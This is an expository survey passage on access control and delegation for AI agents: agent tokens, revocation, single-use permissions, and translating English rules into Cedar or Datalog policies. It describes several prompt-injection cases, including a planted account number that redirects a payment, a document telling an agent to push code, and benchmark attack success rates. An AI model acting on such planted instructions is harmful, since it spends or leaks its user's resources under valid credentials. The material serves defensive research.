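The booker can use Acme's hotel rates and travel account, but the payroll system refuses it because it acts in the wrong role. If Acme later gives travellers another benefit, Maya's agents get it without a new signature, which is convenient if Acme is careful about what it attaches to the role. The derived fact also includes Maya's name, so a hotel can tell whose trip it is. RTD doesn't limit how far the role can be delegated, though, so Maya would still want something like the 0 in her SecPAL assertion.

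### Trusting statements and lending authority

The older languages use "delegation" both for trusting someone's *statements* and for *lending authority*. Relying on a university to certify enrollment is trusting a statement. The student is enrolled or not regardless of what the university signs, so somebody could check whether the certificate is wrong. Maya, by contrast, lends authority. The assistant's signature on assertion 3 creates the booker's permission to charge her, which did not exist before.

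SecPAL writes both with `can say`. RT keeps them apart, so acting in a university's role doesn't let an agent certify students.

An agent receives both. The booker reports the flight's price, €420, and the airline's account number, and then it spends Maya's money. If an attacker plants a notice on the airline's page saying that the account number has changed, and the booker accepts it, the booker signs a payment to the attacker. Nobody has stolen the booker's key, the amount is within the limit, and all four steps of the derivation still succeed.

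In 2002 a valid signature was decent evidence that the key's owner meant the statement, unless someone had stolen the key. A signature from an agent that reads hostile text still identifies the agent, but an attacker may have chosen the words. This makes the agent's statements less trustworthy and lets the attacker influence how authority that Maya delegated to someone else is used. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, connects this with the *confused deputy*, an old name for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid credentials.

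The two problems need different remedies. Limits on lent authority hold the attacker to at most €450 per charge, but the damage from a false statement has no such limit, since one wrong account number can redirect every payment that relies on it. The service would do better to take the number from the airline's own signed statement and have the booker only forward it, much as Chux in DKAL used Crypto only as a reporter.

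In their November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its permissions from information that may change them. In their example, an agent is permitted to send a report to a partner's contact person. A trusted directory can establish that this is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would require a new permission, which no document can grant. Restricting the format of an answer doesn't help much, because even a bare "yes" to "is this draft approved for release?" can lead to the release of confidential data if it comes from someone with no right to approve.

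### Identity tokens

Many proposals start from OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an app access a user's data, such as a calendar, without the user's password. The user approves a fixed list of permissions, called scopes, and an authorization server issues the app a token for those scopes.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents. According to the summary in *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), one token identifies the user and another describes the agent, including its model and tools. The user signs a third token, which refers to the other two and sets the scope and expiry of the agent's authority. A payment service can then distinguish Maya's assistant from Maya herself.

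This leaves the booker. *AI Identity* (2026), a review published in April, notes that OAuth assumes a single step of delegation, from one client to one server. The review found no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a token that lists every step of delegation. A server must check the whole chain, and no step may pass on more authority than the delegator had. As for the other restrictions in Maya's assertion, the proposal recommends but does not require a time limit, and it makes a limit on the chain's length optional.

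With ordinary OAuth tokens, the assistant also has to ask a central server each time it needs a narrower token for another agent. The holder of a biscuit or macaroon can add restrictions without asking a server. Tomašev and colleagues name both as possible foundations for what they call Delegation Capability Tokens. Such a token might let an agent read one project folder on a Google Drive server and do nothing else there. They present the tokens as an illustration, and nothing in their framework has been built or measured. They also discuss AP2, a payment protocol in which a signed *mandate* authorizes an agent to spend. The mandate limits how much Maya can lose, but AP2 has no way to check whether the agent did its job or to recover the money.

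### Two token systems that exist as software

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, did build such tokens, in Python and Rust. For a single step, AIP uses an ordinary signed token. For longer chains it uses a Biscuit, to which each agent adds a signed block. A user fills in a few values, and the software generates the Datalog. For the booker it might produce:

```
check if tool($t), ["flights"].contains($t);
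check if budget($b), $b <= 45000;
check if depth($d), $d <= 1;
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-11T18:00:00Z;
```

The budget is in cents, and a depth of 1 lets the assistant hire the booker but stops the booker from hiring anyone. The budget only sets a ceiling for one token, so the software that runs the agents has to add up what they actually spend. Every delegation must also include a reason for auditors to review, but the agent writes it, so a misled agent can supply a plausible one.

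In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to requests that took 2.75 seconds on average. It also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, a hundred of each of six kinds. Plain signed tokens stopped four kinds but were certain to miss delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation without a stated reason, because they have no rules about either. None of the attacks misused a permission that the agent really had. Prakash leaves that problem, which costs Maya her €420, to other defences.

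*InterSAGE* (2026) objects that every AIP verifier has to run a Datalog engine. Its competing protocol instead narrows permissions by intersecting sets and checking signatures. That would be enough for the four checks above, which only look up a value in a list and compare three numbers. Only the most advanced of Prakash's policy tiers allows Datalog's recursion. Datalog would be more useful if the payment service accepted any booker certified by any accredited body, because that takes a rule that joins two statements, as RT's linked roles do.

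Veski and colleagues chose macaroons over Biscuits for CAPMAS because Biscuits' public-key signatures and embedded rules make them slower and larger. Each agent must list the permissions it passes on, and a call succeeds only if the permission is on every list and every agent in the chain may use it. They considered having agents list forbidden actions instead, but omitting an entry from that list would pass on too much access, while omitting a permission only blocks a call.

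Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for OAuth's token exchange. For now, users wouldn't notice the difference, because complete requests averaged 10.8 seconds over ten runs, and the language model accounted for about 10 of those seconds. CAPMAS still needs the central server, because a service must consult it before acting on a token. It also relies on the agents' code to record their names correctly. Veski and colleagues concede that a malicious agent could insert the name of a more privileged one, and suggest that the network software add the names instead.

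### Delegation as relations

Tokens carry authority from place to place. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep it in one graph instead. They take an existing permission schema for the Zanzibar-style system OpenFGA and add delegation to it without changing what people may do. In Datalog, the core of their rules is:

```
acts_for(A, U) :- delegated(U, A).
acts_for(B, U) :- acts_for(A, U), delegated(A, B).

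can_view(A, D) :-
    viewer(D, U), acts_for(A, U), in_scope(A, D).
```

An agent can view a document if it has an active session in the document's project or department and a chain of delegations to it starts with a person who can view the document. A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time. If that person loses access to the document, the agent loses the access it had through them when the system next checks, without anyone revoking a token.

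Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent never gets access without such a person, chain and session, but the proof guarantees only that *some* person qualifies. Suppose Maya and Bob use the same assistant in the same department, and only Bob may view a certain document. The published rules would apparently let the assistant open it while working for Maya, because they don't link the session to a particular user. RTD's `forRole` has an argument for that user. A schema designer could fix this by adding a condition, but the case is ordinary enough that the basic rules should cover it.

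In one of their examples, an agent called DocReader reads a design document containing a planted instruction to push a company's code to production. DocReader can't push code because it has permission only to read. A second agent may push code if the planner that coordinates the agents delegates that permission to it. Ibrahim and Li correctly conclude that reading the document cannot by itself cause a push. However, the planner reads DocReader's report, and if the report includes the instruction, it could lead the planner to delegate the permission.

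The added rules were tested on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 786,000 stored relations. The median check took at most 6.8 milliseconds, and up to a third longer than without agents. The mean check time more than doubled in the largest tests, so a minority of checks became much slower.

### Withdrawing one delegation

Revocation is easy to define when delegations form a tree, but agents complicate it because several of them may delegate to the same specialist. Suppose Maya's assistant and her calendar agent have each allowed the booker to read her itinerary, and the booker has allowed an airport-transfer agent at another company to read it too. Maya then withdraws the assistant's delegation to the booker.

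Many systems would cut off the booker and everyone below it, although the calendar agent's delegation still stands. A system that can only revoke within one company has the opposite problem, because it can miss the transfer agent when that agent really should lose access. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right answer as

$$T(R, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R),$$

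where $G$ is the graph of delegations, $R$ the set of withdrawn ones, and reach the set of agents that some unbroken chain connects to a person or other trusted starting point. An agent loses its authority if it had a chain before and has none afterwards.

| Delegation withdrawn | Who loses access |
|---|---|
| assistant to booker | nobody |
| calendar agent to booker | nobody |
| both | the booker and the transfer agent |

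Systems that handle withdrawals one at a time get the last line wrong. Neither withdrawal affects anyone on its own, so a program that computes the two effects separately and combines them revokes nothing. When Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs, it missed at least one revocation in about 21% of cases.

A Datalog engine with all the facts in one place needs no special mechanism for any of this. It deletes the withdrawn facts and computes the least fixed point again. Convincing another company that an agent has no remaining chain is harder, because proving an absence requires complete information. In VERA, the company that runs an agent signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. Whoever issues the revocation sends these lists for the agents that lose authority, along with a surviving chain for each of the others. The receiver checks this evidence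 without contacting a central server, much as SD3's small checker verified its evaluator's proofs. The method fails if a company signs a false list.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several delegators. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right answer in only 36% of them, and revoking within one company did so in 49%. They designed the workflows themselves, so these figures don't show how often agents have several delegators in practice. Checking the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, nearly all of it on signatures. This delay is acceptable because a receiver checks the evidence once per revocation, not at every tool call.

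VERA requires only one surviving chain, so a policy that requires two approvers would need a different formula. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation, so the transfer agent can keep reading the itinerary until its company receives notice. AIP avoids this problem with tokens that last less than an hour, which suit a quick search better than a trip that takes days to arrange.

Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential, however promptly, doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that nobody can recall information a recipient already has. If the booker's payment request times out and Maya then revokes the booker's authority, the booker can't try again, but Maya still has to check with the payment service to find out whether the first request went through.

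### When the user changes her mind

Users often want to change an instruction without withdrawing it. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who books flights for two passengers and then moves one of them to another day. Asking for every approval again would be tedious, but keeping all the old approvals would be unsafe.

The system records what each approval depends on. The new date invalidates B's old flight and its price but doesn't affect passenger A's booking. If B's new flight costs 120 dollars and the approved limit was 100, the system asks the user only to raise B's limit. It also distinguishes current values from authorized ones, so the 120-dollar fare still needs approval even though it is up to date. The user can change her own limits this way but can't override the airline's rules. In tests with three language models on the airline and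 retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the system made agents' actions safer than existing guards did, while task completion stayed strong. It relies on developers to specify, for each tool, what evidence and approvals a call needs.

### What gets lost between systems

Deployed systems are well behind these designs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, mainly standardise how endpoints identify themselves, and their permissions are fairly coarse. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

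Better tokens wouldn't be enough if a restriction is lost between the policy and the service that enforces it. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. But the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The credential is valid, so the mail server would deliver any text to anyone. Maya has the same problem if her bank's interface has a permission for payments but no field for a limit.

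Zhou and Zhang therefore want systems to check that the user approved everything the final credentials and rules allow. They suggest that software could do this automatically if both the user's approval and the final permissions were written in a decidable language, such as Datalog. That is too optimistic, because comparing recursive Datalog policies is undecidable, a problem Cedar's designers set out to avoid. The check would need a narrower language, such as Cedar's, or a fixed and finite set of agents, tools and recipients. It would also need an accurate description of what each tool does, and a tool may start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or arguments.

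## 2026: Permissions that are used up

Under Maya's policy the booker could charge her €420 twice, because nothing in the policy counted charges. Instructions such as "send at most one email" or "this approval is good for one payment" have the same problem. A first attempt in Datalog might be

```
may_send(A) :- approved(A).
```

Once the engine derives `may_send(mail1)`, the agent can send that email any number of times, because Datalog rules only add facts and using a permission doesn't remove it. Adding `not sent(A)` to the rule's body helps only if some other program stores `sent(mail1)` when the email goes out. If the agent submits the email twice and the engine evaluates both requests before that program stores the fact, both emails go out. If the program loses the record, the agent can send the email again, so a missing fact grants access here as well.

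DeTreville's example of a customer who may play a film twice requires this kind of counting. Becker and Nanz made it possible by letting a policy delete facts after a request. Other researchers looked for a logic in which using a permission removes it.

### Proofs that spend their premises

In *linear logic*, a proof uses up its assumptions, as buying a coffee uses up the money. *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge* (Garg, Bauer and colleagues, 2006) bases a logic for access control on this idea. A year later, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues built a working version, described in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*. Its proofs may use some assumptions any number of times but must use others exactly once.

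Suppose Alice signs a credential that lets Bob open her office once. The logic stops Bob from using it twice in one proof, but he could copy the signed file and use it in another proof tomorrow. Each such credential therefore names a *ratifier*, a server that counts its uses. Bob completes his proof and then sends it to the ratifier, which records the use and signs a confirmation that is valid only for that proof. Bowers and colleagues chose to count uses at this point because counting during the search for a proof would use up credentials on failed attempts, and counting when the door checks the proof would leave no way to tell from the proof alone whether it was valid.

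A proof may also use up several credentials at once, such as credentials for money and a cinema seat. The ratifiers must record either all of these uses or none, since otherwise Alice could pay for a film that has sold out. In the protocol that ensures this, the number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers. So linear logic specifies which uses to count, but a server outside the logic still has to count them.

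### More rights, fewer songs

In a monotonic language, adding permissions never reduces what anyone can do. This isn't true when permissions can be used up, as Barth and Mitchell (2006) found in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, a study of the licences that music players enforce. In one of their examples, which *Agenra* repeats, a licence allows one play of song a, b or c, and one play of song d by a certain date. A customer can play a and then d. Suppose the seller then extends the dated right to cover a as well. The industry's rules require the player to use dated rights first, so playing a uses up the dated right, and the player then refuses to play d.

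A cleverer player would not solve the problem. Barth and Mitchell prove that it affects every *online* algorithm, meaning one that must decide which right to use as each action occurs. A small case shows why. Take a licence with two rights, each good for one play:

- right 1 covers A or B;
- right 2 covers A or C.

The customer plays A. If the player charges right 1, she can no longer play B. But she could have played A and then B under a narrower licence in which right 1 covered only B, because the player would have had to charge right 2 for A. If the player charges right 2 instead, she loses C in the same way. The player can't predict which song she will want next.

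Barth and Mitchell describe two solutions. The first restricts licences to the largest class for which an online algorithm can avoid the problem. The second lets the player revise its earlier choices. When the customer asks for B, the player now counts A against right 2 instead of right 1.

### Agenra's two lists

Agenra applies counted permissions to agents' tool calls. In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The application installs the policy before the agent starts, and this is the core of it, in shortened form:

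```
contract deliver_report {
  resolve target: Lookup() -> destination
  user: [ message.send(@target), ... ]
  application: same
}
```

Nobody knows Alice's address when the task begins, so the policy has a slot for it called `target`. Only one particular directory lookup can fill it, so a document that gives a new address for Alice has no effect. If a second lookup returns a different address, the monitor closes the slot for the rest of the task. The directory has to be trustworthy, because the monitor would accept a wrong address from it.

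Every call needs a permission from both the user's list and the application's list. Each permission can be used once unless the policy sets another quota, and uses are counted separately for each list. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the monitor refuses the second. An email to two recipients counts as two uses.

The monitor counts the call against both lists before the mail tool runs and never reverses this. Alice therefore can't get her report twice, but she may not get it at all if the mail server fails. A policy can also require a reviewer's approval. Each approval covers one exact call and works only once, so the agent needs a new one even if it produces an identical summary.

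A compiled core written in Lean makes these decisions. Cedar's proofs are about a model of its engine, whereas many of Agenra's are about the functions that run. These include proofs that no counter exceeds its quota and that every address in a slot came from the designated lookup.

The proofs don't make up for a rule that the policy's author forgot. The first version of the report policy required the email's text to be public but didn't restrict where it came from. When Agenra's designers replayed calls from their agent trials, that version allowed five emails whose text came from the wrong source. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that selects the public fields. An agent could still run that tool on an attacker's document, and preventing that requires another rule.

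### Deleting A and B

Agenra uses the first permission on the list that matches a call and still has capacity. Suppose an agent may delete two files, A and B, once each:

1. delete B, once
2. delete A, once

A developer then extends the first permission so that it covers either file:

| Sequence | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| A, then B | allowed | A uses permission 1, so B is refused |
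| A, then A | second deletion refused | allowed, through permissions 1 and 2 |

The change blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. Ordinary tests could easily miss both effects, because each file can still be deleted on its own and a trial run that deletes B first succeeds.

The monitor could look for a better assignment, which would help if the agent submitted both deletions together. But the monitor would still allow two deletions of A, and when calls arrive one at a time, Barth and Mitchell's result applies. Agenra's designers therefore kept the simple rule and check each revision of a policy before it takes effect.

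### Certifying a revision

Let $P$ and $A$ be the user's and the application's lists, and let $\text{Adm}(P, A)$ be the set of complete call sequences, with their results, that the monitor admits. A revision to $P'$ and $A'$ preserves all old workflows if

$$\text{Adm}(P, A) \subseteq \text{Adm}(P', A').$$

There are too many sequences to try them all, so Agenra instead looks for a relation between the old counters and the new ones. Whenever the relation holds and the old list has enough left for a call, the new list must have enough left too, and the relation must still hold after the call. If the relation holds at the start, it then holds after any number of calls.

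Three kinds of change always have such a relation:

- **Appending a permission at the end.** The monitor reaches it only when no earlier permission can pay, so every old workflow uses the same permissions as before.
- **Raising a quota.** The new list may pay with an earlier permission than the old list did, but only where the old list had already exhausted that permission. It is spending capacity that the old list never had.
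- **Swapping two neighbours that never match the same call.**

For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it. As with SD3's evaluator, a wrong proposal does no harm, because the check rejects it. An email can contain any text, but no permission depends on the text, so the certificate covers every possible text without listing any.

A certificate doesn't mean that the new policy is safe. Agenra's designers tested changes to the deletion policy against six legitimate workflows and a list of forbidden sequences, and all four combinations occurred:

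| Change | Workflows kept | Allows a forbidden sequence |
|---|---|---|
| swap the two permissions | 6 of 6 | no |
| append another deletion of A | 6 of 6 | yes |
| remove the deletion of A | 1 of 6 | no |
| let the first permission cover A too | 4 of 6 | yes |

Agenra has to check safety separately, by searching all call sequences up to a chosen length. For the report task, the search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight, so it suits only short tasks. When the designers raised the quota for sending to two, the change received a certificate, and the search found a sequence with a second approved email.

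### Fifty-one revisions

The largest test of the certificates used 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. An independent program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved the old workflows and 30 broke at least one. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. It certified 16 of the 21 through the three simple kinds of change and the other five through a proposed relation.

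The proofs predict the zero. The 21 are more informative, because the method can fail to certify a harmless revision. But the designers wrote the revisions, so the result doesn't show how often real changes would pass. They also certified one real change, in which the open-source app builder Dyad raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten. The match was imperfect because Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the quota after a while, and Agenra's model does neither.

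The guarantee assumes that tools return the same results under both policies and that the monitor handles one call at a time. Agents often make several calls at once, as they did in Palumbo and colleagues' airline tests, and Agenra's lock would make those calls wait for each other. The proofs also don't cover the Python code that translates policies for Lean and then runs the approved call, so a mistake there could let through a call that Lean never checked.

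Trials with live agents add little evidence for Agenra. Attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a short check that the designers wrote by hand. No attack succeeded against newer Claude models on GitHub tasks, even without a guard.

### When the reply gets lost

Agenra's rule against refunds is harsh on an agent whose request times out, but issuing a new permission for the retry is dangerous. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 with a single-use token. The transfer succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests a new token and pays again, even though the payment was approved only once. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents often repeated a call in this way.

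The CapLease system keeps one lasting record for each combination of an action and the user's confirmation, no matter how many tokens refer to it. A retry carries the same key as the first attempt, and a bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again. If the bank doesn't support such keys, CapLease can't guarantee that the payment happens only once. An ordinary server database with the same records gave the same protection, so the protection comes from the record rather than the token's format.

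An approval can also become outdated between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the agent actually did, and in five, the approval remained valid after a change, such as a rewritten script. The paper proposes that the service making the change should check the approval, make the change, and use up the approval if it is good only once, all in one indivisible step. This closes the gap only for services that build in the check.

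### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tracks permissions with a *Petri net*, a model of a process in which tokens sit in places and each step removes some tokens and adds others. This model suits permissions with limited uses. In a *coloured* net, tokens also carry data, and a step can have a condition, called a guard.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay. Before the agent sees any outside text, a separate language model turns the request into a token that permits one payment of $100 to BillPay. Tool results go to a different place in the net, where they can supply values but never create a permission. If a planted instruction changes the recipient to Mallory, the guard's check fails and the payment doesn't go out.

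ToolFence handles failures more flexibly than Agenra. It reserves one use of the permission before the call, counts it as used if the tool confirms success, and restores it if the tool confirms that nothing happened. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until somebody finds out what happened.

The results with the model Qwen3-max were:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Success without defence | Success with ToolFence |
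|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | tool results | 21.2% | 0% |
| MCPTox | tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| ASB | tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| AgentLAB | many records in a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, runs took 1.63 times as long as without a defence, compared with 12.95 times as long for CaMeL, a stricter system that turns each request into a program and runs it in a restricted interpreter. All four models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might resist more of these attacks without a defence.

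Most of this protection seems to come from checking arguments. Without those checks, the attack success rate on ASB rose from 5.1% to 24.0% with another model, Llama 3.3. In a separate test, adding the limit on uses cut the share of unauthorized calls that ToolFence accepted from 45% to 6% on banking tasks and from 40% to zero on ASB. The researchers had added repeated calls to this test, so the size of the drop partly reflects how many they added.

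When the original permissions don't cover a step, a second language model, the reviewer, can add a permission during the task. The agent completed 44.3% of ASB tasks under attack with the reviewer and 35.8% without it. But in long tasks, attackers can spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks necessary, and the reviewer may then grant too broad a permission.

### Recursion, distribution and analysis

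Neither system lets policy authors define recursive rules. Agenra can trace a value back through a chain of copies, but only because its designers built that test in. A policy author can't define nested groups, or accept students of any university that an accrediting board has certified. This limit matters little for a single task with a handful of tools. A company with many users would need another system to work out who may do what, and could then pass the result to a counter. In CapLease, likewise, one component decides whether an action is permitted and another counts its uses.

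Counting uses also makes it harder to check permissions across several services. Two services can safely check copies of the same Datalog proof at the same time, but if each holds a copy of a counter with one email left, the agent can send two. Agenra and ToolFence keep their counters in one place. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), any service can verify the signature on a permission token, while a central gateway tracks how many uses remain. An agent can't delegate a larger budget than its own. That rule alone doesn't limit the total, since an agent with three uses could give three to each of two helpers. CapLease therefore subtracts each delegated share from the delegating agent's budget.

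RT's shortcut of checking only the largest reachable policy doesn't work with counted permissions, because a more generous policy can refuse a request that a narrower one allows. This happened when widening the first permission blocked the deletion of B. Agenra's certificates replace the shortcut for some revisions. ToolFence has nothing comparable, and its reviewer can add permissions that nobody could have examined beforehand.

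No algorithm can compare every pair of recursive Datalog policies, but counting can make a complete comparison possible. If an Agenra policy has finite quotas and a fixed list of possible calls and results, the agent eventually runs out of permissions, so a program can compare two versions in full, as the independent check of the 51 revisions did. The number of sequences to check grows quickly with the quotas.

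## 2025–2026: Who writes the rules for agents

Developers already write rules for agents in ordinary English. Coding agents read instruction files, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which contain instructions such as "run the tests before committing a change." An agent may ignore such a sentence, but a monitor can enforce it once somebody has turned it into a formal rule. In the PERMIS studies, people had to keep to a fixed grammar, and many still confused granting a permission with delegating it. A language model accepts any wording and produces a formal rule within seconds, but somebody still has to check that the rule means what its author meant.

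### What developers ask for

In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files from public GitHub projects that were new or active in 2026 and classified the statements about what an agent may do. They excluded stubs, projects without code and projects with faked popularity. In 90% of the projects, some rules depended on the order of events, such as a ban on committing before running the tests. Over 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service. The paper doesn't report how many projects they examined.

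These are shares of projects, and one sentence about tests is enough to put a project among the 90%. The share of *rules* is much lower. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split the instruction files of 64 popular projects into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 required, forbade or restricted some action. Only 16% of these rules depended on earlier events, but 81% of the projects had at least one that did. A language that judges each request on its own would therefore miss few rules overall, but at least one in most projects.

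*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that, in τ²-Bench's customer-service policies, ordered steps made up 54% of the telecom company's requirements but less than 5% of the airline's and the shop's.

Missing context affects far more rules than order does. Zheng and colleagues found that only 26% of the rules that software could check included everything needed to enforce them. Another 64% required knowledge of the project. For example, "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. Another 9%, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval, depended on the current task.

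### One sentence in Cedar

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use the example of a musician who shares her new album through a web app. In condensed form, one of her rules is "Band members may download any track that is not under embargo." A correct Cedar policy would be:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"downloadTrack",
    resource)
when {
    resource.album.band.members.contains(principal) &&
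    !resource.underEmbargo
};
```

If a model leaves out the last condition, the policy is still valid Cedar and passes a syntax check. But if someone has separately approved the statement that nobody may download an embargoed track, a solver can check the policy against that statement and return a counterexample, such as Alice from the band downloading one.

Suppose the model translates "band members" as `principal.role == "band member"`. This lets members of *every* band on the app download the album. The solver doesn't detect the mistake, because the statements it compares all use the same vocabulary, in which a band member is anyone with that role. A person has to notice it when reviewing the vocabulary, or think to ask whether a drummer from another band could get the album.

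In AutoCedar, a reviewer (a person or another model) therefore approves the vocabulary and each condition before a model writes the policy. AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate *floors*, which contain requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what it may allow. When a draft fails, AutoCedar sends the model an instruction to tighten or loosen it, along with any counterexample. On 100 benchmark tasks, a model reached a passing policy in 94 when it received only Cedar's own error messages and in all 100 when it received AutoCedar's more specific ones.

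### Two checks and a drafting loop

Palumbo and colleagues propose two checks for policies that a model has translated into Datalog for FORGE. *Coverage* means that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and *faithfulness* means that the text justifies every rule. Coverage fails if the model skips the sentence about band members, and faithfulness fails if it invents a limit of ten downloads a day. The mistake about roles could pass both checks, because the rule corresponds to a sentence in the text, unless whoever compares the two thinks of other bands. Palumbo and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the translation. They treat a failed check as a sign of a translation error or an ambiguous requirement, and in both cases somebody must revise the Datalog before FORGE enforces it.

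Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a model draft rules from more than a policy text. It also uses descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks that show where a rule is too strict, and failures under attack that show where one is missing. Z3, a widely used solver, then tests the draft against fixed safety statements. For each statement $A$ it looks for a situation $r$ and a decision $v$ such that

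$$P(r,v) \wedge \neg A(r,v),$$

meaning that the policy $P$ produces a decision that $A$ rules out. If Z3 finds one, the model revises the draft. Otherwise the draft goes to administrators for review.

The search can be exhaustive because ActGov's rules use a finite set of properties, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source, instead of actual addresses or files. When the agent runs, a language model assigns some of these properties, so a mistake can still let a harmful call through.

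The solver also accepts a policy that refuses nearly everything. In a test without human review, three models each wrote rules that kept successful attacks below 1%. The agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks without any defence, 53% under one model's rules, and about 30% under the other two models' rules.

### Amazon's authoring tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells companies a tool for writing agent policies in natural language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March, three months after a preview. A developer can write, for example, that the refund agent may process refunds only below $500. According to AWS, the tool generates candidate Cedar policies, validates them against the descriptions of the available tools, and uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions. A gateway outside the agent's code then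 applies the policy to every tool call. Companies can first run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, so they can find rules that are too strict before enforcing them.

Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so it can't require an approval before an action or ban contact with outsiders after the agent has read confidential data. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported on Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds such conditions. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends the tool for writing policies in English to Dogwood, so the tool now covers the kind of rules about the order of actions that most projects in the FAVA study contain.

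According to Vatsa and colleagues, AWS's tool checks for general defects, such as rules that conflict or have no effect. It doesn't compare the policy with a separately approved version of each requirement, so it could miss a forgotten embargo unless the omission also caused a conflict.

### How often translations are right

The clearest measurement comes from AutoCedar's 200 test cases, each pairing an English requirement with a reference policy. A translation counts as correct only if a solver confirms that it allows exactly the same requests as the reference. A model that wrote the policies directly got 132 right, and the same model working within AutoCedar got 178. Another 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were wrong because the floors and ceilings were wrong. In 17 of these, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied, so most of the remaining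 errors gave people too much access. Real documents would probably be harder to translate, since a language model wrote these requirements from precise specifications. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

Another test used 316 requests based on requirements for course registration, conference management and health records. In this test, the models also had to create the vocabulary. AutoCedar decided 268 requests correctly, compared with 109 for direct generation. Nearly all of AutoCedar's failures were requests that its vocabulary couldn't express.

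Measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers score the output. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) translates sentences into a US standard that represents policies as graphs. The output exactly matched the human annotation for only 30–64% of sentences, but it was faithful to the sentence 95.7% of the time. The paper also reports that an earlier system's five automatic tests caught only 9.2% of the errors its designers had deliberately added to correct policies.

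Some studies measure whether translated rules compile, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. In the ActPlane study, GPT-5.5 turned 607 rules from instruction files into code that compiled, at about three cents per rule. In a separate test of 38 rules translated by another model, the monitor detected 77% of violations. It also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 runs that obeyed the rules, nearly always because a translated rule was too broad. After the model revised its rules once, using the missed violations as feedback, detection rose to 95%, but this was measured on the same runs.

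In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for medical agents into Cedar and replayed recorded runs against it. They take the high number of blocked runs as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy than an earlier hand-coded version, which implemented 23 of the 88 rules. But the translation blocked 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks in which an agent tried to change a record. Without a count of how many blocks were correct, the high number of blocks could equally mean that the rules are too strict. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules may lead developers to switch protection off.

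### Fixed policies or a new one for each task

Palumbo and colleagues require people to fix the policy before the agent starts. They contrast this with Conseca, a 2025 system in which a language model writes a policy for each task. A monitor can enforce such a policy strictly, but the policy isn't guaranteed to reflect what the user wanted. With a fixed policy, people can review the rules and run a solver on them in advance, and a model's mistake during a task can't change them. Palumbo and colleagues accept that, as a result, FORGE can't adapt to unforeseen tasks.

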